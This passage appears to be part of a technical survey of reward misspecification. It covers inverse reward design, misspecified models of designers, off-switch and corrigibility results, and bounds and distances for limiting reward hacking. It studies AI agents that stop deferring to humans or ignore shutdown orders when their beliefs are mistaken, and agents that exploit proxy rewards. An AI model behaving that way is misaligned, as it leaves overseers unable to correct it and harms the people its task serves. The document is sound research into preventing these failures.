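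These results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody knows how to define precisely. The further claim that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture. The paper's argument for it is that an accurate account of human bias would need a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

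IRD has the same symmetry between a reward and its opposite. Its likelihood depends on β and the true weights w only through their product, so a designer with competence β and weights w writes each proxy with the same probability as one with competence −β and weights −w. The second designer reliably picks proxies that do badly by her own standards. An agent that started with even odds between the two designers would keep even odds however many proxies it saw. IRD avoids the problem by assuming that β is positive, which seems safe enough for most designers. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative*, because no observation can establish it.

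### Errors in the model of the designer

Some errors in the agent's fixed model of how people choose are harmless, and Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which ones in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the person's true reward R* leads to behaviour g(R*), while the agent believes a reward R leads to behaviour f(R). With unlimited data, the agent settles on some reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). The error is harmless if R_H is always equivalent to R*, for example in the sense that both rank every possible policy in the same order.

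Their central lemma applies to any model that, if correct, would recover the reward up to equivalence. An error in such a model is harmless exactly when it amounts to swapping the person's reward for an equivalent one. They also prove that two rewards are equivalent in the ranking sense, meaning that they rank all policies alike, if and only if one can be turned into the other through three kinds of change: multiplying by a positive constant, moving reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average, and *potential shaping*, which gives each state a value Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step.

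A wrong β is therefore harmless in this setting. A noisy person with β = 1 behaves exactly like one with β = 0.1 whose rewards are all ten times as large, and rescaling the rewards doesn't change the ranking. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function as a candidate and assume unlimited data, so the agent can compensate for a wrong β by learning rewards on the wrong scale. The robot in the earlier lava example had one proxy and two candidates of fixed size, so it couldn't rescale the rewards to compensate, and β determined whether it drove into the lava.

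*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a result that fits this explanation. Its robot infers a reward from a person's orders. If the robot picks the reward that makes the orders most likely, it takes the same actions whatever level of rationality it assumes the person has. If it uses the posterior mean, its actions can change, because the assumed rationality determines how much weight the orders get relative to the prior.

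Suppose instead that Alice's bias is consistent, and she always judges routes as if the lava penalty were half its true size. She then makes exactly the choices of an unbiased designer with half the lava penalty. The agent's model fits perfectly, the agent converges on half the penalty, and nothing it could observe would contradict this. Coarser data can't correct the error either. Skalse and Abate show that an error that does harm when the agent sees one kind of data also does harm when the agent sees only something computed from that data, such as the feature counts that IRD takes from a route. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), relaxes the demand for equivalence and characterises which errors in the model keep the error in the reward below a chosen threshold.

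### Options that the designer never had

The agent also has to assume what else the person could have chosen. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, ask whether it is better to assume too many options or too few. In their example, a person uses a joystick to show a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee. She wants to keep the cup upright, but even her best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. If the robot assumes she could have made any motion, it infers that she wants the coffee spilled, because most of the alternatives would have spilled less.

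In the worst case, a robot that overestimates the person's options provably becomes completely certain of the wrong reward. If the robot underestimates them, the worst case is that it believes she had only the option she took. Every reward explains that choice equally well, so the robot keeps its prior.

The same thing can happen with a designer choosing among proxies. Suppose Alice's training course has a short route over one lava tile, a longer route over three lava tiles, and a still longer route with no lava. Her software can't detect lava, and none of the formulas she can write with the remaining features produces the lava-free route. She dislikes lava, so she writes the proxy that leads over one tile. The robot initially gives equal probability to three possibilities: she avoids lava, she doesn't care about it and wants the shortest route, or she seeks it out. If it assumes that she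 chooses perfectly, its conclusions depend on which routes it thinks her proxies could have produced:

| Routes the robot thinks Alice could have produced | Avoids lava (true) | Doesn't care | Seeks lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tile or three tiles (correct) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| One tile, three tiles or none (too many) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One tile only (too few) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

IRD is likely to make the error in the second row if it sums over every possible combination of weights, because a real designer probably considers only a few.

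The agent can't count on learning the true set of options by waiting for more demonstrations, because people rarely demonstrate options they consider bad. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person chooses between two options with β = 5, there is at most a 29% chance of seeing the worse one in fifty demonstrations. They instead have the robot generate alternatives that are similar to what the person did, or simpler. For a reward function, the agent might generate small or clumsy edits of the file that Alice handed over.

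Their proofs assume a perfectly rational person. The opposite happened in simulations by Freedman and colleagues, where a robot that assumed too few options tended to be overconfident and one that assumed too many tended to be underconfident. The noise in the robot's model of the person probably explains this. In the earlier dirt-and-grass example, extra proxies that lead to dirt weakened the robot's belief that grass is bad, while extra proxies that lead to grass strengthened it. With a noisy designer, a larger set can therefore raise or lower the robot's confidence, depending on which proxies it contains. The advice to underestimate is well supported as protection against the worst case with a competent designer, but less well supported as a general rule.

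Freedman and colleagues also found that most errors about the options did no damage. In each of the five classes of error they tested, with 24 cases per class, the median loss was zero. A few cases were very bad, mostly where the person lacked the best option and her options only partly overlapped with those the robot assumed she had. The researchers prove that the expected loss is zero when the robot is as likely to assume too much as too little, provided that the person would make the same choice from either set. This offers little reassurance to a designer whose tools always err in one direction. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so she demonstrated a long one through lava. The robot assumed that she had considered and rejected a lava-free route that ended elsewhere. It finished badly wrong and less certain than it should have been.

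### A designer who is wrong about the world

Steinhardt and Evans describe somebody who walks to a café and finds it closed. An observer who assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. Designers make the same kind of mistake as the walker when they write a reward for a world that works differently from the real one.

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) represents what the designer wants as a set of *expectations* about how often the agent visits certain states, such as "never enter this room". The designer accepts a reward function if, in the world she imagines, every policy she thinks the agent might choose would meet her expectations. The reward function fails if at least one policy that is optimal in the real world violates an expectation.

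They prove that sometimes no reward function is both acceptable to the designer and successful in reality. In their example, one switch leads to a safe end state and another to an unsafe one, but the designer believes the reverse. Any reward she would accept favours the switch that is actually unsafe. A reward that favours the other switch would work, but she would reject it.

A robot using IRD knows how the switches really work, so it calculates that her proxy leads to the unsafe state. It then assumes that she approved of this outcome and concludes that she wants the unsafe state, with a confidence that depends on β. She would have seen the mistake if she had run the proxy once and watched, so the danger comes from proxies that she checked only in her head.

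Mechergui and Sreedharan say their theorem rules out methods like IRD, which look for a single reward that applies in both the intended and the actual environment. That seems too strong. In their setting, a reward attaches to a state and an action, and the agent can't act in the end states, so the designer can only reward pressing a switch. If she could reward reaching the safe state, the same reward would work in both environments, because the agent knows what the switches actually do and would choose accordingly. The example does show that rewards for particular actions depend on the designer's beliefs about the world, and that the agent may mistake those beliefs for preferences.

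Their own method infers the designer's expectations from the reward. The agent simulates the designer's imagined world and finds the states that every optimal policy visits there, which might be goals, and the states that no optimal policy visits, which might be forbidden. It then looks for a real-world policy that visits all the possible goals and avoids all the possibly forbidden states. If none exists, it asks her about the states that cause the conflict. On five kinds of gridworld with up to 144 cells, the method needed about 1 to 14 questions on average and under five minutes of computation.

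The version of IRD used for comparison violated between about 1 and 6 expectations on average. However, that version did not compute a posterior. It rewarded the possible goals and penalised the possibly forbidden states, so the comparison is weak evidence about IRD itself. The new method also needs an accurate model of the designer's false beliefs. The experiments supplied this model and correct answers to every question.

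### What happens to deference

In the off-switch game, where a robot can wait for a human to approve its plan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait for the human is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C).

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's approval rises with the plan's true value, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers only if Δ is positive. As σ² shrinks to zero, the first term disappears, so a robot without doubts gains nothing by deferring. σ² and μ describe the robot's *belief*, so a false belief can remove the incentive to defer just as a true one can.

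In the earlier example, the short cut over lava is worth +1 if lava is harmless and −10 if it is harmful. If the human makes the wrong decision 1% of the time, a robot that gives harm a probability of 0.5 expects −4.5 from acting at once, 0 from switching itself off and about 0.45 from waiting for the human's decision, so it waits. When Alice's proxy had led through lava in training, the robot's belief in harm fell to 0.00006. It then expects 0.999 from acting and 0.990 from waiting, so it acts without waiting for the human. The robot stops deferring once its belief in harm falls below about 0.001, so the mistake in Alice's proxy that makes correction necessary also makes the robot unwilling to accept it.

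Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecification to future work, and Milli and colleagues studied it using a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. With a correct model, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that obeys blindly, and it does better if the human sometimes errs. If the model lacks features that the human cares about, the robot obeys less than it should, and in simulations it could do worse than blind obedience. It will never follow some orders, because no candidate reward makes them the best action. This would happen to the robot whose colour channels can't represent a good target together with bad lava and bad grass.

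Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs a case in which uncertainty gives no protection. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework that includes the off-switch game.) A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Only the human knows θ. In 10% of games, a programming error flips the sign of the θ term, so the robot calculates 2 or 54.

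The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, but it calculates that the risky action is better whatever θ is. The human's instructions could only provide information about θ, so the robot ignores them, including an instruction to shut down. Planning for the worst case wouldn't help, because the worst outcome the robot considers possible for the risky action is 2, which is still better than 1. The human loses 50 in 5% of games, which contributes −2.5 to the average, and no game yields more than 2, so the average is negative whatever strategy the human uses. As Carey points out, the theorems about deference don't apply because they assume that the robot's posterior is correct.

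### Repairs and their costs

**Wider hypothesis spaces.** Giving the robot a weather feature would solve the mud problem, and allowing for hyperbolic discounting solved the procrastination problem. Milli and colleagues found that irrelevant extra features do far less harm than missing ones. A robot with extra features is more obedient than one with the true model, but it eventually gains just as much. They recommend erring towards the more complex model.

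Widening the space slows learning and requires much more computation, and IRD already has to sum over billions of proxies in a modest example. Each added feature that didn't appear in training is also one more thing for a cautious planner to avoid. If the space includes every kind of irrationality, the agent can't learn the reward at all, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. Carey argues that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so real systems will use shortcuts, which can contain errors of their own.

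Assuming a less competent designer, by setting a low β, slows the mistake but doesn't prevent it. In the lava example, a robot with β = 0.1 was still unsure whether lava was harmful after one bad proxy. But if Alice repeats the error in ten proxies and the robot treats them as independent, the probability it assigns to lava being harmful falls to about 0.001.

Extra uncertainty also makes the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot in the off-switch game produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the correct posterior's. Inflating the uncertainty strengthens the incentive to defer but lowers the value, and the loss is greater when the robot has more actions available. Letting the agent infer the amount of noise is more promising, since this allowed the first procrastination model to move away from its wrong conclusion, although only after three more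 days of evidence.

**Detecting poor fit.** In the mud example, the winning candidate predicts about 12 grass proxies in a hundred, and Alice wrote 30. A robot that compared these numbers would know something was wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should fall back on a safe default policy whenever a person does something that is impossible under its model.

Milli and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure. Their robot obeys its first ten orders without question. For each one, it checks whether a reward estimated from that order alone would have led it to obey, which should nearly always be the case if its features are adequate. If the check fails too often, the robot obeys permanently. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen long-run results when they weren't, but the robot cannot act on its own judgment during the trial period.

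The test can't detect an error that fits the data. Carey imagines a robot whose world model treats a good action and a bad action as the same. The robot watches the human choose the good one every time, predicts this perfectly, passes the test, and then always performs the bad one. Alice's consistent underestimate of lava would also pass. IRD has a further difficulty because a designer often provides only one proxy, and almost any single proxy will fit some candidate.

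Carey also considers a robot hard-coded to shut down when told to, regardless of its posterior. In the example with the sign error, this raises the average the human can achieve from below zero to 0.9. But the faulty version of the robot will avoid situations in which the command works if it can.

Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it do so even when nothing is wrong. Giving it exactly the reward it expects from carrying on works if avoiding the button would reduce its reward, but fails if avoiding the button would bring even a trivial gain. Carey concludes that designers need a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify, works even if the prior and the reward are wrong, and gives the robot no incentive to remove it. He thinks this is feasible within the same framework, but doesn't construct such a module in the paper.

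## Measuring the quality of a proxy

Inverse reward design (IRD) assumes a value for β, which represents the quality of the proxy. Several researchers have tried to measure that quality directly. Their measures differ mainly in whether they compare the proxy with the true reward only in states that people normally visit or in every state the agent could reach. A measure that covers more states supports a broader guarantee, but computing it requires knowing more about the true reward.

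### Correlation with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the premise that a designer usually imagines some typical behaviour and picks a reward that tracks the goal under that behaviour. In the paper's traffic example, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, a sensible choice because higher speeds go with shorter commutes under normal driving.

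They measure a proxy's quality using a *reference policy*, a known way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. The measure is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation r between the proxy reward and the true reward across the states and actions the reference policy visits. If r is above 0, the proxy is *r-correlated*. If P and T are the proxy and true rewards, each shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, then r is the average of P × T over the policy's visits (its occupancy measure).

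This definition allows the proxy to be very wrong in states the reference policy rarely or never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues allow this because they found that realistic proxies can differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. Requiring a small gap everywhere would exclude those proxies, and "unhackability", an earlier and much stricter requirement, would exclude nearly all proxies.

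The reference policy also sets the threshold for reward hacking. In this framework, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for an r-correlated proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For example, cars that maximise average speed block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Maximising the negative of the true reward also gives poor results, but it doesn't count as reward hacking because that function was never a reasonable proxy.

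### How much a policy can gain from the proxy's errors

Suppose a new policy earns more proxy reward than the reference policy. Let x be the gain in average reward per step, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under the reference policy. The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward, measured in its own standard deviations:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (x − √(1 − r²) × √χ²).

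Here χ² ("chi-squared") measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the reference policy's. It is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the squared change in how often the policy visits the pair, divided by how often the reference policy visits it.

The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and an error, P = rT + e. Under the reference policy, the error has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². Under the new policy, its mean may be positive, and this mean is the proxy reward the policy collects from errors alone. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². Subtracting this bound from x leaves the part of the gain that must come from rT, and dividing by r converts that part to true reward.

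Dividing by the reference policy's visits matters because r limits only the average squared error over those visits, so the error in a rarely visited state can be very large. With r = 0.6, it can be as large as 8 standard deviations in a state with 1% of visits and 80 in a state with 0.01%. The penalty for moving into rare states therefore has to be much higher. Raising a state's share of visits from 1% to 10% adds 0.81 to χ², while raising it from 0.01% to 10% adds about 100.

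Developers commonly use a different penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, when they train language models on human feedback. It grows with the logarithm of the ratio of visits. In the same two cases the state would contribute 0.23 and 0.69, so its contribution only triples when the state is a hundred times rarer.

Developers also usually apply the KL penalty to the actions a policy chooses, not to the states those actions lead to. This makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single answer to a prompt, but it matters over longer tasks. In a glucose-monitoring example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, so its actions look almost the same, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The same paper proves that almost no penalty on action distributions alone can support a lower bound like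 the one it derives.

### Planning for the worst true reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) applies worst-case planning to the same setting. The set of candidate true rewards contains every function whose correlation with the proxy is r under the reference policy. The agent then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across the set.

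They find the worst candidate with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a quicker way to see the answer. Any candidate has the form T = rP + √(1 − r²) × U, where U is uncorrelated with the proxy and has variance 1. The new policy gains r × x from the first part whatever U is, so an adversary can do harm only through U. It does the most harm by making U low wherever the new policy's visits have increased by more than the proxy accounts for. The total shift in visits has size χ², of which x² lines up with the proxy, so χ² − x² remains for the adversary to exploit. This gives the bound in their Theorem 1:

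true gain ≥ r × x − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − x²).

This value is the exact worst case over the set, so it is never lower than the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues. The agent maximises the worst case directly.

### When the bounds guarantee an improvement

The two formulas look different, but some algebra that comes from neither paper shows that they are positive under the same condition. The first is positive when x is greater than √(1 − r²) × √χ². For the second, square both sides of r × x > √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − x²) and cancel r²x², which leaves x² > (1 − r²) × χ². So for a policy that gains proxy reward, both bounds guarantee an improvement only if

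x / √χ² > √(1 − r²).

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour and cannot exceed 1. The right side falls as the correlation rises.

Suppose a policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward, so x = 1, and χ² = 1.21, so √χ² = 1.1. (These numbers are illustrative and also come from neither paper.) With r = 0.6, the penalty in the first bound is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, so the guaranteed gain is 0.12/0.6 = 0.20 standard deviations of true reward. The max-min bound gives 0.6 − 0.8 × √0.21, or about 0.23. With r = 0.4, both bounds are about −0.02, so a gain in true reward is not guaranteed. If the policy has to change its behaviour more to get the same proxy gain, so that χ² = 4, r must exceed about 0.87 to guarantee a gain in true reward.

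| Correlation r | Smallest x/√χ² that guarantees an improvement | Largest χ² allowed when x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 1.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 2.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 50 |

Since χ² can't be less than x², a gain of one standard deviation needs a χ² of at least 1. A proxy with r = 0.2 therefore leaves almost no room above that minimum, so it can justify only changes that follow the proxy almost exactly.

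A policy that fails the test may still be an improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy would raise both rewards but no policy has a positive bound. In a version of their construction with r = 0.5, Alice's robot finds the road closed on a third of its trips, drives over dirt on a third, and drives over grass on a third. The true rewards for these outcomes are 0, +1 and −1, and the proxy rewards are −1, +1 and 0. If the robot takes the dirt whenever the road is open, its true reward rises by 0.82 standard deviations. This policy still fails the test, because x/√χ² is only 0.5 and the test requires 0.87.

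A robot that maximises either bound would then keep to the reference policy, whose bound is exactly 0. So if r is right, the robot never does worse than the reference policy, though it may not do better. How good that is depends on the reference policy, because neither bound compares the robot with the best possible behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues add a corollary that if the reference policy is already close to optimal, a new policy with a positive bound is at least as close.

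### Gaps in the correlation approach

Calculating r requires some access to the true reward. Liu and colleagues suggest labelling a sample of the reference policy's states and actions with their true rewards, computing the correlation in the sample, and using a standard formula, Fisher's z-transformation, to put a confidence interval around it. The designer can then use the lower end of the interval as the value of r.

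Suppose the sample correlation is 0.6. The 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.79 with 30 labels, and from about 0.46 to 0.71 with 100. In the example with χ² = 1.21, the break-even correlation is 0.42, so a cautious designer could accept the new policy after 100 labels but not after 30. These intervals assume independent samples and roughly bell-shaped rewards. Successive steps of a single drive are not independent, so a designer who labels them would need more labels.

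Rare disasters are a bigger problem because a sample can easily miss them. A proxy might match the true reward, with a standard deviation of 1, in every state except one that the reference policy visits once in 10,000 steps. In that state, the proxy gives an average reward while the true reward is −200. This lowers the correlation from 1 to about 0.45, but 99% of samples of 100 would not include the state and would show a perfect correlation.

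The agent must also estimate χ². Both groups train a classifier to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's, and use its output to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each one. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on this estimate's error that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data.

The most serious gap is that both theorems assume the new policy never visits states that the reference policy doesn't visit. If it does, the formula for χ² divides by zero, and as Liu and colleagues point out, the worst candidate can assign these states an arbitrarily bad reward. IRD was designed for these cases. If Alice's reference policy is ordinary driving on a course without lava, even r = 1 provides no evidence about lava. A robot that strictly applied either bound would avoid lava, but only because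 nobody had driven on it.

Liu and colleagues also have a version for true rewards that are linear in known features, so that anything learned about dirt under the reference policy applies to dirt everywhere. This doesn't help with lava, because the method has to invert a matrix of average feature products under the reference policy, and the matrix can't be inverted if a feature never occurs there.

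### Distances between reward functions

Another weakness of correlation is that it can give equivalent rewards different scores. Suppose Alice changes her proxy to add 1 for every tile the robot moves towards the target and subtract 1 for every tile it moves away. With little discounting, this is potential shaping, so the proxy is equally good with or without the change, but its step-by-step correlation with the true reward can be very different.

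*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance that removes shaping before comparing reward functions. EPIC first puts each reward function into a standard form. For a step from state s to state s′, it subtracts the average reward for steps out of s, adds the discounted average for steps out of s′, and subtracts a constant. If the reward has been shaped, the potentials of s and s′ cancel out. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen *coverage distribution* of steps, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards are at distance 0, uncorrelated ones at 0.71 and exact opposites at 1. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes, EPIC ignores scale and constant shifts as well as shaping.

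A distance is useful if it limits *regret*, the true return that an agent loses by following the best policy for the proxy instead of the best policy for the true reward. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and γ is the discount factor. K describes the coverage. It must be large enough that neither optimal policy, at any time, makes any step more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does.

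The bound is loose. With γ = 0.9, ‖R‖ = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, regret cannot exceed 20. Even with perfect coverage (K = 1), the bound is 160 × D, so it is informative only when D is below 0.125. This requires a correlation above about 0.97 between the standardised rewards. With K = 10, the correlation must be above about 0.9997.

In return, EPIC's guarantee also holds in environments with different rules of movement, because the distance doesn't depend on those rules. It can cover lava too, if somebody puts lava into the coverage distribution and knows its true reward. But according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), covering everything makes EPIC evaluate learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate.

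*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) adapts the comparison to a single known environment. Its family of distances, called Standardised Reward Comparison, also removes the effect of moving reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average, which EPIC does not. The method then divides what is left of each reward by its size and measures the distance between the results. Two rewards at distance 0 rank all policies in the same order.

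A STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, so worst-case regret must be low when the distance is small and high when it is large. The upper bound holds for any pair of policies, including those of a partly trained agent. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives neither bound when regret is defined this broadly; the theorem of Gleave and colleagues covers only optimal policies. Any other distance that gives both bounds can differ from STARC only by bounded factors, so there is little room for a better one.

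These results apply to one environment at a time. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret for all environments, because if an environment moves the agent at random regardless of its actions, every policy does equally well and the regret is always zero. Skalse and colleagues assume that the agent can reach every state, and remove any state it can't. A STARC distance that Alice computed for her training course would therefore leave out lava.

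### The angle between two rewards, and when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compares the proxy with the true reward using an angle, a member of the STARC family. A policy's return is the dot product of its occupancy measure and the vector of rewards, as in the earlier formula w·φ. The angle is measured between the two reward vectors after removing any part that affects all policies equally. It is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

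The angle between the proxy and the true reward offers one explanation of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise it. The possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides. An agent that starts inside the shape and optimises the proxy moves in the proxy's direction, and its true return also rises as long as the angle is below 90°. When the agent reaches a side, it slides along that side in whichever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may be more than 90° from the true reward, in which case the true return falls while the proxy return continues to rise.

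This picture leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward lies within 30° of the proxy. As long as the agent moves within 60° of the proxy's direction, it must be within 90° of the true reward's, so it can't lose true return. Beyond 60° it might. For a general limit θ, the agent should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy return) / (change in behaviour) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow).

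(The paper's pseudocode prints this inequality the wrong way round, so anybody who implements the rule should follow the theorem.)

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small gridworlds, random environments with up to 512 states, and tree-shaped environments. They made each series of proxies by blending the true reward with a second random reward in different proportions. In 19.3% of the experiments, stronger optimisation of the proxy first raised the true return and then lowered it. That percentage is for random blends, and human designers may make quite different mistakes. The stopping rule prevented the drop in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It has to stop whenever *some* reward within the angle would start to fall, even though most of the others would keep rising.

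The rule also depends on θ being a true upper limit. If θ is too large, the agent stops too early, but if it is too small, the agent can in the worst case do as much damage as one with no stopping rule.

The stopping rule is almost the same as the earlier condition on x/√χ². Both compare the proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour with the sine of an angle, which is √(1 − r²) for a correlation r because r is the angle's cosine. They measure the change differently. The correlation method divides each squared change by how often the reference policy visits that state and action, while Karwowski and colleagues weight all states and actions equally. With equal weights, an error about lava counts as much as an error about dirt if the agent can reach both, so knowing θ would protect against lava. But Alice can't know θ without bounding her errors about lava in advance, which she can't do because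 she hasn't thought of lava.

### Low test error, high regret

Developers usually judge a learned reward model by its *test error*, its average error on examples held back from training. Skalse and colleagues explain that a low test error isn't enough, because it shows only that the model is accurate on the kind of data in the test set, and optimising the model leads an agent to different data.

Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 options. The reward model is exactly right about 999 of them, which are worth between 0 and 1. It rates the last one at 2, although its true value is −9. If the test set samples all options equally, the average error is 11/1,000 = 0.011, which looks excellent. But the agent picks the option with the highest rating, so the bad option is a thousand times more common in its choices than in the test data, and the agent's regret is about 10.

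That choice would have failed the test based on the correlation bounds. If the other 999 values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation is about 0.57, so the test requires x/√χ² to reach 0.82. Always picking the bad option gives a proxy reward gain x of 5.1 standard deviations, but √χ² is 31.6, so x/√χ² is only 0.16.

A low test error is still useful because it implies a high r. Laidlaw and colleagues make this point for reward models trained on a reference policy's behaviour. If the mean squared error is a fraction m of the true reward's variance, then r is at least √(1 − m). This protects an agent that stays close to the test data, but the protection weakens as the agent moves away. Suppose the model is very good, with m = 0.01. An option that makes up a thousandth of the test data is then guaranteed to beat the average only if the model rates it more than 3.2 standard deviations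 above average. For an option that makes up a millionth, the threshold is 100 standard deviations.

### What a designer can check

All these guarantees require a number that comes from the true reward, but some checks require only that the designer can recognise good behaviour.

The designer can check a proxy by watching the agent in training, and IRD presupposes this check. It catches a proxy that already produces bad behaviour, such as the boat circling for points. Gleave and colleagues describe two ways it can mislead. The agent may behave badly because the learning algorithm failed, even though the reward is fine. Or, like the ticket-buying assistant, it may behave well under a flawed reward that puts the best option first but the others in the wrong order. Nobody notices this flaw until the best option becomes unreachable. The designer can test for it by blocking the best option during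 training and watching what the agent does.

**Ranking sampled trajectories.** Alice can rank a handful of recorded routes by preference and compare her ranking with the proxy's. Liu and colleagues mention a score of this kind, the "trajectory alignment coefficient" of Muslimani and colleagues (2025), which measures how closely a reward function's ranking matches a person's. Ten routes give 45 pairs to compare, and an unrelated proxy would get about half of them wrong. Rescaling the proxy doesn't change the result, and neither does potential shaping if all the routes have the same start, end and length.

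The ranking's usefulness depends heavily on which routes Alice sees. In the original lava example, she would have immediately ranked the detour above the short cut, without having to name a weight for lava, but only if someone had shown her a route through lava. If all the routes come from ordinary driving, the ranking misses lava just as r does. None of the bounds above takes a ranking score as input, so good agreement between her ranking and the proxy's is evidence for the proxy but doesn't limit regret.

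**Comparing independent proxies.** If two people independently write rewards for the same task, we can compute the EPIC distance between the rewards without knowing the true reward. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the rewards are 0.4 apart, at least one is 0.2 or more from the true reward. Agreement is harder to interpret. Gleave and colleagues suggest that when several methods arrive at similar rewards, those rewards are more likely to be correct, but two designers may also agree because they both forgot the same thing, such as lava.

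**Comparing with a reference policy.** Alice can estimate the proxy gain x and the divergence χ² by running the two policies, without knowing the true reward. Rearranging the earlier condition gives the correlation r that the proxy must exceed, √(1 − x²/χ²). She still has to judge whether her proxy is that good, but a specific figure is easier to judge than quality in general. If the new driving policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward at a χ² of 4, she has to believe that r is above 0.87. She can also list every state that the new policy visits and the reference policy never did. If lava is on the list, no value of r is high enough, and she has to decide about lava herself.

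## Theoretical limits on what an imperfect proxy can support

The bounds on correlation and distance describe when optimising a proxy is safe. Nearly all the theorems about when it is unsafe assume an agent that maximises one fixed reward function. They also cover an agent that averages over its posterior, because this amounts to optimising the mean of the candidate rewards. Agents that plan for the worst case, ask questions or fall back on familiar behaviour each need a separate argument.

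### Unhackable proxies

Ideally, raising the proxy reward would never lower the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines two reward functions as *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. Ties don't count as opposite orders, so an unhackable proxy may treat two policies as equal when the true reward does not.

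One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone (truly worth 1) than for cleaning the other two rooms (truly worth 2). Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that gives 1 for each room gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) than for cleaning the kitchen alone (truly worth 3).

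In this example, the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also act at random. Under the proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom, a robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, averages 0.5, and one that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0. Their true scores are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the two robots in the wrong order, and allowing random actions has made it hackable when it wasn't before.

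Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions where every state is reachable. Their result applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy along with every small adjustment to that policy's action probabilities. Two reward functions can be unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them is *trivial*, giving every policy the same value. The set of all stochastic policies contains an open set, and so does the set of policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy therefore doesn't help.

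This is because, unless the angle between the two reward vectors is zero, some direction is less than 90° from one vector and more than 90° from the other. Changing behaviour in that direction raises one return and lowers the other, and a small enough change stays within an open set.

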